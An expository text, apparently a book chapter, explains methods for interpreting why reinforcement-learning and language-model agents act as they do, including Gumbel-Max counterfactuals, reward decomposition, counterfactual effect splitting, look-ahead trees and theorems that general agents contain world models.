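| Score | 2.0 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Random number | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 2.09 | 2.93 | −0.63 |

The robot goes right. Left scores 0.1 higher than right, but the noise adds 0.94 more to right than to left, so chance explains why the robot goes right instead of left. The scores explain why it doesn't brake, since right scores 2.9 higher than braking and the noise adds only 0.66 to that gap.

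With the noise on record, the robot's makers can ask what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Suppose a bicycle was leaning against a wall on the left. They paint it out of the picture, and the score for the left rises to 3.0. With the same noise, the sum for the left is 3.09, so the robot would have gone left without the bicycle. If the score had risen only to 2.5, the robot would have gone right anyway. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same procedure to a language model. It records the noise used to generate a piece of writing, changes the model's input and adds the same noise to the new scores.

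If nobody stored the noise, the makers can still narrow down what it was. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a simple method of drawing new noise many times and keeping only the draws that lead to the action the agent took. In the bicycle case with the score of 3.0, the robot would go left in about 47 percent of the kept draws and still go right in 53 percent, so the makers would have probabilities instead of the definite answer the stored noise gave them.

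The answer also depends on how the software draws an action. Suppose the robot instead draws a single number between 0 and 1, as in the earlier braking example, and goes left below 0.51, right from there to 0.97, and brakes above that. It draws 0.96 and goes right. If the left side had been closed, the interval for going right would have run from 0 to 0.95, and the same draw would have made the robot brake. Forbidding an action the robot didn't take would have changed what it did. This can't happen with Gumbel-Max, because removing a losing option leaves the winner in place.

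Oberst and Sontag call the underlying property counterfactual stability. An agent that took action $i$ would have taken a different action $j$ under changed conditions only if the change multiplied $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s. They prove that Gumbel-Max has this property, but stress that no one can tell from any amount of data which method produced a set of choices, since both methods give the same probabilities. The makers of an agent can read its code to find out. If their robot draws from intervals, then braking is the true answer, even though it seems odd. Chance events in the environment have no such code, so counterfactuals about an action's effects are harder to settle.

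Software often keeps a seed, the starting number from which a program generates all its random numbers. According to *Break Step* (2026), vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, gives each request with a seed its own generator, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce its random numbers. *DiFR* (2025) uses shared seeds to check on companies that run models for others. A verifier recomputes which piece of text the model should have produced and compares it with what the company delivered.

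Hydari and Iqbal caution that a seed reproduces a run only if the model, input, decoding settings and numerical details are also the same, and that it can't keep a web page or a database from changing. In a counterfactual run, the changed agent may use random numbers at a different rate, which shifts all its later draws, so it is safer to store the noise separately for every step and action.

### Value estimates and choices

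Many agents, called actor-critic agents, have a network with two outputs. The actor gives a score for each action. The critic gives a single number, the value, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on. During training, an action becomes more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. After training, removing the critic's output would not change any of the agent's actions.

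Explaining the value therefore does not explain the choice. Rain may lower the robot's value because it slows the whole trip. A map of what affects the value would then highlight the puddles, although they do not affect which side of the lamp post the robot takes. Conversely, a small shift of the lamp post can determine which side the robot takes while hardly changing the expected reward.

Actor and critic usually share most of the network, so what matters to one often matters to the other, but an investigator has to test this. Removing the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun was one such test. The value does help determine the move in agents that search, because it enters the search through $Q(a)$.

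Value-based agents have no actor. Their network estimates, for each action, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$, a number of at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) takes the action with the largest $Q$. Chen and colleagues studied it in Pac-Man and other games. In such an agent, the estimates of future reward do cause the action, but only the differences between them matter, as with logits.

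### Comparing two actions by kind of reward

Mishra and colleagues built a tool that explains why an agent chose one action and not another. The tool trains a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no conditions, to imitate the agent, then lists the conditions that lead to each action. These explanations are easy to follow, but they describe the tree, which could predict the same actions from different features than the agent uses.

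Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, make the agent's own estimates readable instead. A designer usually builds the reward from several parts, such as a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing, and the agent receives only the sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the parts separate and let the network learn a $Q$-value for each, so that

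$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2).$$

The difference $\Delta_c$ shows how much reward of kind $c$ speaks for action $a_1$ over $a_2$. For a value-based version of the delivery robot, the comparison might be:

| Kind of reward | Brake | Go on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 6.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Jolts to the parcel | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
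| Battery use | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |

The robot brakes because the lower expected penalty for collisions outweighs the delay. The list would be harder to read with a dozen kinds of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of braking add up to 2.5, so the advantage of 3.5 for collisions is enough on its own. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that none of the listed advantages could be left out. For braking, it adds only the delay.

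The parts must all assume the same future actions. An earlier method called HRA doesn't ensure this, because it trains each $Q_c$ as if the agent would afterwards do whatever is best for reward $c$ alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the best overall action in the next state and update every part as if the agent will take it. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their network came close to the correct values in a small grid world where they could compute them.

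In that grid world, the comparison reveals why the HRA agent kept walking into a wall in a cell directly below a treasure until time ran out. Its $Q$-values for treasure were about right, but it also expected gold from every action except the one that reached the treasure and ended the game. Its gold estimate was calculated as if it would fetch the gold later, and its treasure estimate as if it would take the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such explanations misleading because the estimates don't match what the agent will get. But this one accurately explains the agent's choice, because the false expectation of gold kept it at the wall.

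A second case concerned agents that land a simulated spacecraft. They received a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, and shaping rewards, which are small rewards that guide learning by encouraging such things as flying slowly and getting closer to the pad. Near the ground, a successful agent preferred firing its main engine to doing nothing. According to the comparison, this was mostly because of the rewards for speed and distance. An observer would probably assume that the agent was avoiding a crash, but the expected crash penalty had hardly any influence, either then or at most other moments the researchers examined. The comparison also exposed a fault in training, because some HRA estimates for pure penalties were large positive numbers, although the true value of a penalty can never be positive.

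The method needs a reward that divides into meaningful parts and an agent trained with that division from the start. It also doesn't show what in the observation led to the estimates. A lower expected penalty for collisions might be due to the dog behind the van or to the van itself.

### Correct reading, wrong action

When an agent chooses badly, it may have misjudged the situation, or judged it correctly and still picked the wrong action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests eighteen language-based systems that choose from a list of actions, to tell these two failures apart. Seventeen are fast systems that score the listed options without writing anything. The other, GPT-6.1 Sol, reasons before it answers.

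The comparison covered 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, coding and other tasks. In each situation, the systems chose the next action and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was holding. The systems could not see any of these answers when answering other questions or choosing the action.

The six most accurate systems chose wrongly more often when they misread the situation. They erred in 30 to 38 percent of situations where they had answered at least one factual question incorrectly, compared with 10 to 21 percent where all their answers were right. But 73 to 85 percent of their wrong actions still came in situations where every answer was right, largely because these made up 83 to 94 percent of all situations. Even perfect answers to these questions would therefore leave most of the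 errors in place.

Li and colleagues calculated in the simulators that some actions marked as wrong were as good as the best one. This was true of 34 percent of GPT-6.1's actions marked as wrong after correct answers in the household simulation, and 96 percent in the cooking game. The rest are unlikely to be random slips, since the fourteen better fast systems all failed after correct answers in the same 141 situations, and chance would predict no such situations.

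A wrong action after correct answers points to a fault in the decision only if the questions cover what the decision requires. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the system at all. Take all situations $S$ that have the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient if

$$\bigcap_{s\in S} G(s)\neq\emptyset,$$

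which means that at least one action is right in all of these situations. If the only question put to the robot is whether something blocks the pavement, the answer is yes both when the left side is free and when the right side is. No single way of passing is right in both cases, so a robot that answers correctly and then turns the wrong way may have lacked a fact nobody asked about. Comparing situations two at a time isn't enough. Three situations with the right actions {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} share an action in every pair but have none in common.

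Most real situations can't pass this test with certainty, so Li and colleagues generated 1,200 that do. Each had an ordered list of four rules, with the instruction to apply the first one whose condition held, and a history from which the system could learn whether the conditions were true. The history also contained four irrelevant facts, each suggesting an action outside the rules. JEV, a commercial decision model, answered the questions about the conditions almost perfectly. It always chose the correct action when given only the relevant facts, but chose correctly in 79.1 percent of cases when given the full history.

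| What JEV received | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% |
| The history and a summary of the relevant facts | 97.4% |
| The history and a summary of the irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The facts alone | 100% |

In about half of its 251 errors when choosing from the history, JEV applied a later rule although an earlier one also held. In most of the others, it followed one of the irrelevant facts. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's own answers, 99.6 percent of the actions were correct. This is good evidence that JEV had access to the facts but failed to combine them. Not all models have this weakness, since Gemma-4-31B, an open model, chose correctly from the history 99.1 percent of the time. GPT-6.1's errors were mostly misreadings.

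The remedy worked much less well in the original situations. Supplying correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points for all but two systems. In the household tasks, telling JEV the next intermediate goal, such as finding an object or heating it, added 16 points, while telling it the facts needed for planning added 5. The apparent failure to use known facts was therefore partly a failure to work out what to do next.

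Changing a fact gives more direct evidence than comparing answers. In the customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues altered one field of a record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma and two other models answered every question about the altered records correctly, but changed their action in only 22 to 57 percent of 83 matched cases.

Li and colleagues stress that their evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show which computation inside a system produced an action. A correct answer about a fact doesn't prove that the system used that fact when it chose. The question may prompt the system to extract a fact that it doesn't extract when it only has to act. To rule this out, researchers would have to read and patch the activations while the system chooses, as they did for the chess positions in which Leela found the right move but played another. Outsiders can't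 do that with a model such as JEV, which they can use only through its owner's servers.

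## How an action's effects return through the environment

Suppose the delivery robot has to reach a house across a busy road. The house is to its right, but the robot turns left because the only crossing is 50 metres that way. Nothing in the camera picture makes the turn look sensible. A saliency map might show that the kerb affected the scores, and a trace of the network might show how. But the turn makes sense only because it takes the robot to the crossing, where it can cross the road to reach the house.

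The turn also changes what the robot sees afterwards. A minute later the camera shows the crossing, and the robot stops to wait for traffic. It stops because it sees the crossing, which is in view only because the robot turned left.

### Two routes along a corridor

An earlier observation can affect a later action through the agent's memory and where the agent has moved, as with the dog and the van. An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to tell how much each route contributes.

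An agent enters a corridor where a sign says which way to turn at the far end. Today it says left. The agent keeps this in memory, and it also walks along the left wall, so that the wall is close on its left when it has to turn. Let $m$ be +1 if the memory stands for left and −1 if it stands for right, and let $p$ be +1 at the left wall and −1 at the right wall. The logit for turning left, which here equals the log odds, is

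$$z = 2m + p + 1.$$

The final 1 is a general preference for turning left. At the end of the corridor, an experimenter can patch the memory, move the agent to the other wall, or do both.

| Memory | Wall | Logit | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 4 | 0.98 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 0.88 |
| Right | Right | −2 | 0.12 |

Flipping the memory alone lowers the probability by 0.48, and flipping the position alone lowers it by 0.10. Flipping both lowers it by 0.86, more than the 0.58 sum of the separate effects. Someone who tested only one route at a time might conclude that about a third of the sign's effect travels by another, unknown route.

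The action's effects return only through the memory and the position. Changing the memory lowers the logit by 4, changing the position lowers it by 2, and changing both lowers it by 6, so the effects add up exactly before the network turns the logit into a probability. Probabilities close to 1 barely respond to a change in the logit, so the position seems unimportant while the memory is intact. Once the memory is wrong, the same change in position lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.12.

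The position's share of the drop is therefore 0.10 or 0.38, depending on whether the experimenter flips it first or second. Shapley values average the shares from the two orders, which gives 0.24 for the position and 0.62 for the memory. This is a reasonable convention, but the agent's workings don't determine a single correct split.

### What would have happened after another action

The experimenter in the corridor can set both values and run the trial again, but people more often ask about something that has already happened. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish asking whether braking hard will avoid an accident from asking whether the hard braking prevented one. The environment's transition probabilities are enough to answer the first question but not the second.

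Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients, and a patient took the first and was not cured. The second would also have failed if both medicines cure the same half, but it would have cured her if each cures exactly the patients the other does not. Trials in which each patient gets only one medicine produce the same cure rates in both cases.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) warn in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the choice between such causal models can change which actions count as causes. They also discuss a puzzle in which one agent reacts to another's action. A bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only if it already contains the antidote, then adds the poison, and the man survives. If the poison stays in the coffee, leaving out the antidote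 kills him, so the antidote seems to have saved him. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the man would have survived anyway. To determine what an action caused, one therefore has to specify whether later actions stay the same or respond to the change.

### Splitting an effect between later actions and the environment

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use this difference to divide up the effect of an action. They compare three runs in which the chance events are the same:

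1. In the actual run, the agent takes its original action and the outcome is $Y$.
2. In the changed run, the agent takes another action, and both the environment and all later actions respond. The outcome is $Y_{\text{new}}$.
3. In the mixed run, the agent takes its original action, so the next environment state is the same as in the actual run. But all later actions are those from the changed run. The outcome is $Y_{\text{mix}}$.

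The outcomes of the last two runs are averages if the record leaves some chance events uncertain. The split is then

$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{new}}-Y}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{mix}}-Y)}_{\text{through later actions}} - \underbrace{(Y_{\text{mix}}-Y_{\text{new}})}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}.$$

The total counterfactual effect is the difference the other action would have made to the outcome. The first term on the right is the part of that difference that passes through the agents' later actions. The reverse state-specific effect starts from the changed run and undoes the action's direct effect on the environment, while the later actions stay changed. It has a minus sign because it measures the result of undoing that effect. The equation is simple arithmetic, since $Y_{\text{mix}}$ cancels out, and the method's contribution is a mixed run that has a clear meaning.

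One of the study's experiments shows why the formula undoes the effect on the environment instead of measuring that effect alone. Two simulated robots carry objects through a grid, and a language model tells them what to fetch and where to take it. One robot picked up a pink object and carried it through a pink corridor, where the penalties are lower for pink objects. If it had picked up a green object, the language model would have sent it through a green corridor, where green objects cost less. The study's reward table gives these penalties for crossing a corridor:

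| Object carried | Pink corridor | Green corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | 100 (the actual run) | 120 to 200 |
| Green | 120 to 280 | 20 to 60 |

Changing only the route or only the object would have increased the robot's penalty, while changing both would have reduced it. In one sampled run with both changes, the penalty was 55 and the two robots' total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0, even though a green object earns less on delivery. The effect through later actions and the effect through the environment are both losses when measured separately, so their sum cannot equal the gain.

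The experimenters also tried changing the language model's instruction instead of the robot's choice of object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through later actions, because the language model can't move anything itself.

The other experiment concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulated AI assistant recommends treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides each one. In one run the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. If the patient had not received those drugs, but the clinician and the AI had still made the later decisions that the drugs would have led to, the probability of success would have been 0.374. This is the part of the effect that passes through their later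 decisions. The remaining 0.446 is the reverse state-specific effect with its sign changed.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, and assigned the larger part to the AI. They also tested this division on 600 failed treatments, using 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. As in the corridor, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI often did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 percent. When the researchers made the clinician increasingly willing to accept the AI's advice, the clinician's share correctly fell to zero.

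How the effect is divided between later actions and the environment also depends on which is measured first. The formula measures the effect through later actions alone and assigns the rest to the environment. Starting with the environment would be just as consistent but would generally give different numbers. In the corridor, the position's share ranges from 12 to 44 percent depending on the order.

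### Assumptions that no data can test

These figures require a causal model of the environment, and the method makes two assumptions about it. Chance events at different steps must be independent, and the model must satisfy noise monotonicity. Suppose the next state is $s' = f(s,a,u)$, where $u$ is a random number, and the possible states are ranked. Noise monotonicity means that, for any given state $s$ and action $a$, a higher $u$ never leads to a lower-ranked next state. In the medicine example, this means that both medicines cure the same half of the patients, so the second would not have helped.

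Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that every set of transition probabilities fits some model with this property. The assumption therefore does not restrict what the environment can do, and ordinary data could not prove it wrong. Without the assumption, the same data allow different counterfactuals.

If there are more than two possible states, the answer can also depend on how one ranks them. In the grid, the experimenters built the causal model themselves, and their estimates matched the true values within the margin of error. For the sepsis simulator they had only the probabilities, so they chose a ranking and repeated the experiment with five others picked at random. The average results led to similar conclusions. This gives some support to averages over thousands of actions, but it doesn't establish that 0.374 and 0.446 would stay the same for this one patient under another ranking.

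### Searching for a better sequence of actions

Changing an early action may improve the outcome only if a later action changes as well, so testing one action at a time can miss the improvement. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the actual one in at most $k$ actions.

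They first estimate what the environment would have done by applying the Gumbel-Max method to the next state instead of the action, keeping only noise that fits what happened at each step. This gives the counterfactual probability $P_t(s'\mid s,a)$ that the process would have moved from $s$ to $s'$ at step $t$ after action $a$.

They then work backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. If $R$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ the action that was really taken at that point, then

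$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,a_t)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\max_{a\neq a_t}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first option keeps the actual action and saves the changes for later, while the second uses one now. This avoids trying every sequence separately, which would be slow even in small problems. With 20 steps and 11 possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ways to change the actions at exactly three steps. The result is a rule for when to change an action rather than a fixed list of changes, because the changed actions might have led to any of several states.

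Tsirtsis and colleagues tried this on records of 73 people who received therapy for depression in 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. Changing up to three themes improved the expected outcome by more than 3 percent for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient it improved by 9.5 percent. The changes suggested for this patient centered on three sessions, beginning when the symptoms had started to get worse. They replaced work on thought patterns with work on becoming more active, which a clinical psychology researcher involved in the original trial considered sensible.

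The improvement alone is weak evidence that the method works, because a search that can keep every original action can't find a worse sequence. Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small gains to mean that most therapists chose almost optimally. That conclusion holds only within their model, which describes each patient by one number. A therapist may have chosen a theme because a patient seemed exhausted that day, and the estimated effect of the theme would then include the effect of the exhaustion. The researchers also had to estimate the effects of 55 combinations of severity and theme from fewer than 1,400 transitions between sessions.

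Using Gumbel-Max is a bigger assumption here than it was for the robot's choice of action, because nobody can look up how chance affects a patient's recovery. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on this choice of causal model.

A better sequence also does not explain why the therapists chose the themes they did, because they could not have known how the patient would respond. Explaining a choice by its consequences requires considering which consequences were likely when the choice was made.

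### Summaries of where actions lead

An abstracted policy graph can show what usually follows an action. Researchers run the agent many times and describe each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "van ahead" or "robot moving". All situations with the same description form one node. Arrows show which actions the agent took and how often each led from one node to another. A graph of the delivery robot might show that turning left at the busy road usually leads to a crossing.

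The graph's accuracy depends on which facts define its nodes. Suppose the sign in the corridor points left and right equally often, and the graph has a single node for "end of the corridor". The agent turns left there in 55 percent of all trials. Someone who follows the arrows from the left sign would conclude that the agent then turns left 55 percent of the time, when the true figure is 98 percent. The error arises because the node combines trials that differ in the agent's memory and position, which determine the turn.

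*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) raises a different objection, that explanations of this kind usually give only the facts relevant to a single action. People tend to want to know what the action was meant to achieve, so the study also considers the agent's goals.

### Looking ahead from one decision

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that looks ahead from one situation instead of averaging over many runs. SPOT needs the agent's policy and a simulator of its environment. It draws 100 actions from the policy in the present state, groups identical ones and simulates what each distinct action leads to. It repeats this from each resulting state and stops after three rounds, producing a tree of possible futures.

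SPOT compares two paths through this tree. One takes the most frequently drawn action at every step. The other takes the second most frequent action first, then the most frequent one at each later step. For each path, SPOT records how the rewards, the critic's value estimates and the traffic change. It then advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. They blocked one lane with a stopped car, too far from the junction for the agent's sensors to detect the queue behind it. Two decisions after the blockage began, SPOT recommended that the operator intervene and choose a different light phase, although the agent's observation looked normal. SHAP could show only which parts of that observation had led to the agent's choice. Gozlan and Goldman conclude that looking ahead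 can reveal problems that don't show up in explanations of a single moment.

The general point is sound, but this example is poor evidence for it. The agent decides every five seconds, so the warning came ten seconds after the car stopped, when hardly any queue could have formed. Fifty decisions later, with the car still in place, SPOT advised the operator to trust the agent. To link the warning to the blockage, the researchers would have to build a tree for the same moment without the stopped car, and they do not report doing so. They also have not yet tested whether SPOT helps operators make better decisions.

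The tree also covers only 15 seconds, and it simulates each action once, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on chance. It can reflect a hidden blockage only because the simulator contains the stopped car. A simulator of a real junction would not contain such a car unless someone had reported it.

Value-based agents have no action probabilities, so SPOT applies softmax to their $Q$-values. Multiplying all rewards by ten would then change the tree but not the agent's actions, because the same action would still have the highest value.

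The agent's network computes an action from the current observation and never builds this tree, which shows what would follow the action. Even if the tree shows that a different phase would shorten the queues, it does not explain why the agent chose the phase it did.

### Outcomes recorded during training

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) tries to recover the future implied by the agent's own estimates, that is, the chain of events the agent intended an action to bring about. It records this information while the agent is learning, and the record is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the agent's $Q$-values.

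Such agreement is possible because a $Q$-value adds up rewards from future situations. Let $H(s,a;s',a')$ be how often the agent expects to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ after starting with action $a$ in situation $s$, with later occasions counting for less. Then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a;s',a')\,R(s',a').$$

The agent normally stores only the total on the left. If the training program also updates $H$ from the same experience, it keeps a record of the events that contribute to that total.

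The study illustrates this with blackjack, where a player can take another card and risk going over 21. Suppose an agent's record for taking a card contains a 60 percent chance of winning 1 and a 40 percent chance of losing 1, which gives a $Q$-value of 0.2. If the real chance of winning is 30 percent, the true value is −0.4. A simulation would show that taking the card is a bad idea, but explaining why the agent takes it requires the record. The study compares a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed set of past games, and shows a forward simulation and the recorded expectation for each.

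The method must be in place from the start of training, so it can't explain an agent that someone else has already trained. Its record also describes what the agent learned in training, not what the agent does afterwards.

An agent can expect a result without aiming at it, so not everything in the record is necessarily intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, when the delivery robot brakes, it may expect both to avoid a collision and to jolt the parcel. If continuing were also guaranteed to avoid the collision, it might be just as good for the robot as braking, which would mean the robot intended to avoid the collision. The robot did not intend the jolt, because a guarantee that continuing would also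 jolt the parcel would not make continuing any better.

### What will happen, what the agent predicts and what it uses

A look-ahead tree shows what will happen if the simulator is right, and a record of expected outcomes shows what the agent predicts, but neither is enough to show that a prediction affected the action. Many agents may make no predictions at all.

For example, walking along the left wall makes the agent in the corridor more likely to turn left later, because the wall reminds it of the sign. With the memory intact, the probability is 0.98 at the left wall and 0.88 at the right one. Training may have established the habit because of this benefit, but the network does not need to represent the benefit. The habit could form just because trials with steps towards the left wall tended to earn more reward, which strengthened the weights connecting the sign to those steps. "It walks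 on the left to remind itself" would then explain why training produced the habit without describing anything the network computes.

A network can also contain predictions that its actions do not depend on, such as a critic's estimate of future reward. To show that an action depends on a prediction, researchers have to change the prediction and see whether the action changes too, as they did with the plan inside the Sokoban network. The delivery robot's makers would have to find whatever represents the crossing ahead and edit it to place the crossing on the right. If the robot then turned right, its prediction of a crossing would be a likely reason for the original turn.

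### When an agent must contain a model of its environment

Some agents must contain information about the consequences of their actions to perform as well as they do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. A world model here is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that one can work out this approximation from the agent's choices, without looking inside its network.

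The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal along with its observation, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can consist of up to $n$ sub-goals to achieve in order, and it can offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

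The proof relies on the agent's choice between two bets. Suppose the delivery robot met these conditions, and someone wanted to know how often it skids when braking on wet leaves. The true probability is 0.3.

1. The investigator gives the robot the goal of braking on wet leaves ten times and either skidding at most $k$ times or skidding more than $k$ times. It has to start by turning left for the first option or right for the second.
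2. With $k=2$, the first option succeeds with a probability of 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so a robot that chooses well turns right.
3. With $k=3$, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it turns left.
4. The switch between 2 and 3 out of 10 shows that the probability of a skid is roughly 0.2 to 0.3. With 100 braking attempts, the switch would come between 29 and 30, which gives a much closer estimate.

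Only the robot's first turn matters to the investigator, who never has to see it skid. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole model. If the true probability is $P$ and the estimate $\hat P$, the error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.3 and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.22 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 if it can handle 101. An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, however, the bound with 101 sub-goals is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. So such an agent need not have learned about rare events, such as a dog running into the road, even though people would most want to ask about them.

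Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from its choices.

The experiments used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could achieve longer goals, and the models recovered from them had smaller average errors. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method may therefore work under weaker conditions than the proof requires, although one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

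*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent sees only in part. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent could reach half the best possible success by tossing a coin between the two bets. Cifuentes also shows that an agent with fixed choices only has to handle goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem requires.

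The theorem's extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the actual states, so the agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. After its first choice, it can act at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always sees the same thing could perform perfectly without any information about the environment.

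Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any general agent must learn a model. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's influential 1991 view that an agent can behave intelligently by responding to the world directly, without an internal model. But the theorem concerns the information in the agent's choices, not the form in which the network stores it. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without containing anything that looks like a prediction. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

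For this reason the theorem does little to explain a single choice. The method combines the agent's answers to many artificial goals to recover how the environment really works, so it may not reveal the agent's mistaken expectations. Richens and colleagues show that the method can recover the agent's own model instead, but only if they assume that the agent has one and largely acts on it. Also, most of the agents that researchers have traced in detail, such as those that play Sokoban and chess, pursue one built-in goal, so nobody can offer them the bets that the proof requires.

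## Language models and robot models used as agents

The networks that played Sokoban and chess and solved mazes each learned a single task. Many newer agents use a large pretrained model as their policy. In the simplest case, a language model writes a command, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. People can read most of what passes from one step to the next, which makes the log easier to follow, but the log does not show which part of the text led to an action.

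### Text as memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each new token from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe this window as the agent's working memory. If $w_t$ is any reasoning the model writes before it acts, one step of the loop is

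$$h_t=(h_{t-1},w_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t),\qquad w_t\sim p(w\mid h_t),\qquad a_t\sim p(a\mid h_t,w_t).$$

Here the internal state $h_t$ is the text so far. The observation $o_t$ is whatever the last action returned, such as a web page or a search result. *ReAct*, an influential design from 2023, alternates reasoning and actions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes this alternation as a way to update plans and handle exceptions.

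Suppose the company that runs the delivery robot uses such an agent to deal with late parcels. The agent looks up an order and receives a record with a new address. It writes "The address changed after dispatch, so I should tell the depot" and sends the depot a message containing the address. Ten steps later, the model can still read the address exactly as it first appeared, whereas the robot's memory of the dog faded at every step. But the address is now also in the message, and perhaps in the agent's reasoning. If the agent uses it again, you can't tell from the log which copy it used.

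### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Most such models build on a network already trained on pictures and text. OpenVLA produces movements as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model produces words. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 have a separate action module. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) explains that this module receives only the values that the larger network has computed from the picture and the instruction.

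Both modules learn by flow matching. Let $x_1$ be a short series of movements from a human demonstration and $x_0$ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes the two in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1,$$

and teaches the module to predict the difference $x_1-x_0$ from the mixture, the pictures and the instruction. To act, the module starts from new random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a series of movements.

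This removes the list of scores that earlier sections relied on. There is no logit for braking, so researchers measure how far the predicted movement shifts when they change something. The result also depends on the starting numbers, so researchers have to reuse them to find out what the robot would have done in the same case with a different picture, just as they had to reuse the noise in the Gumbel-Max method.

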